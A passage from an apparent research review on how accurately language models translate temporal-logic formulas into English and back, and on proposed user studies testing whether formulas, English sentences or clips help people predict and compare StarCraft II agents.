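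Language models write more natural sentences, but there is little evidence on how accurately they translate formulas into English. The closest test is in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which used such translations to catch errors in turning English into formulas. One model turned an English instruction into a formula, another turned the formula back into English, and a third judged whether the two English versions matched. For signal temporal logic, this check scored a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one in only 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For a logic of spatial relations, the figure was 87%. The poor result for signal temporal logic could come from bad translations back into English or from a judge that missed differences, so it doesn't give the error rate of either step.

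Researchers have measured translation from English into formulas much more thoroughly:

| Study | Material | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | 112 aerospace requirements | 44% (GPT-4o) |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements that depend on context | 28% (best system) |
| Ye and colleagues | 100 English engineering requirements | 53% (best systems) |

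In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o misread "unless" as a simple negation and left out the "until" that the sentence required. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that 94% of its system's formulas were grammatical, so a syntax check would miss most of the errors. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues had people check the answers, and their own small model tied for first with Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may do better.

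These error rates probably overstate the risk for extracted formulas, because a formula has one exact meaning and the translator doesn't have to guess, as it would with an ambiguous English sentence. People also made far fewer mistakes when translating formulas into English than the reverse. But someone who can't read the formula may not notice a mistake in a fluent translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having the model explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. It also discusses drawing formulas as timelines.

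A more direct check would be to give someone, or a second language model, only the English sentence and a set of short traces, and ask which traces the sentence describes. A program can compute the right answers from the formula. For U(NOT TargetCC, AirPresent), the traces should include a game in which the agent never gets aircraft and never attacks. If readers think the sentence describes that game, the sentence needs rewriting.

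Yuasa and colleagues object to free-text explanations from language models because nobody can formally verify them. This is a good reason to keep the formula, which a program can test on any number of games. But verifying the formula doesn't verify the sentence that people read, or what they take it to mean. Free text also has some supporting evidence that formulas lack, since participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* predicted an agent's actions better after reading explanations in ordinary English. It makes sense to keep both, with the formula for checking and a tested sentence for reading.

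### What a reader should be able to do

Whether a description is readable depends on what someone needs it for. A person who works alongside an agent needs to predict what it will do. Hurley and colleagues consider this the kind of understanding needed to check a system, but their participants judged whether formulas guaranteed a win rather than predicting a particular agent's moves. Developers need to find faults, and of these experiments, only the small ASQ-IT study tested this.

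None of them asked people to choose between agents, although the StarCraft II games would make such a test easy. Researchers could show people the tactics of the hand-written expert and the trained agent, ask which agent is more likely to win on a map with a Starport and no open lane, and check the answers against the recorded games. Such a question would also reduce people's tendency to approve whatever formula they are shown. For the same reason, Siu and colleagues suggest having people compare several formulas instead of judging one.

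One group should see the formulas, another careful English sentences, another clips, and another only each agent's overall win rate. The expert wins far more often than the trained agent, so people could often pick the better agent without any description. The test should therefore include agents with similar win rates but different strategies. If people who read the formulas did no better than those who saw only the win rates, the formulas might be useful for automatic checks, but they would not help people understand the agents.
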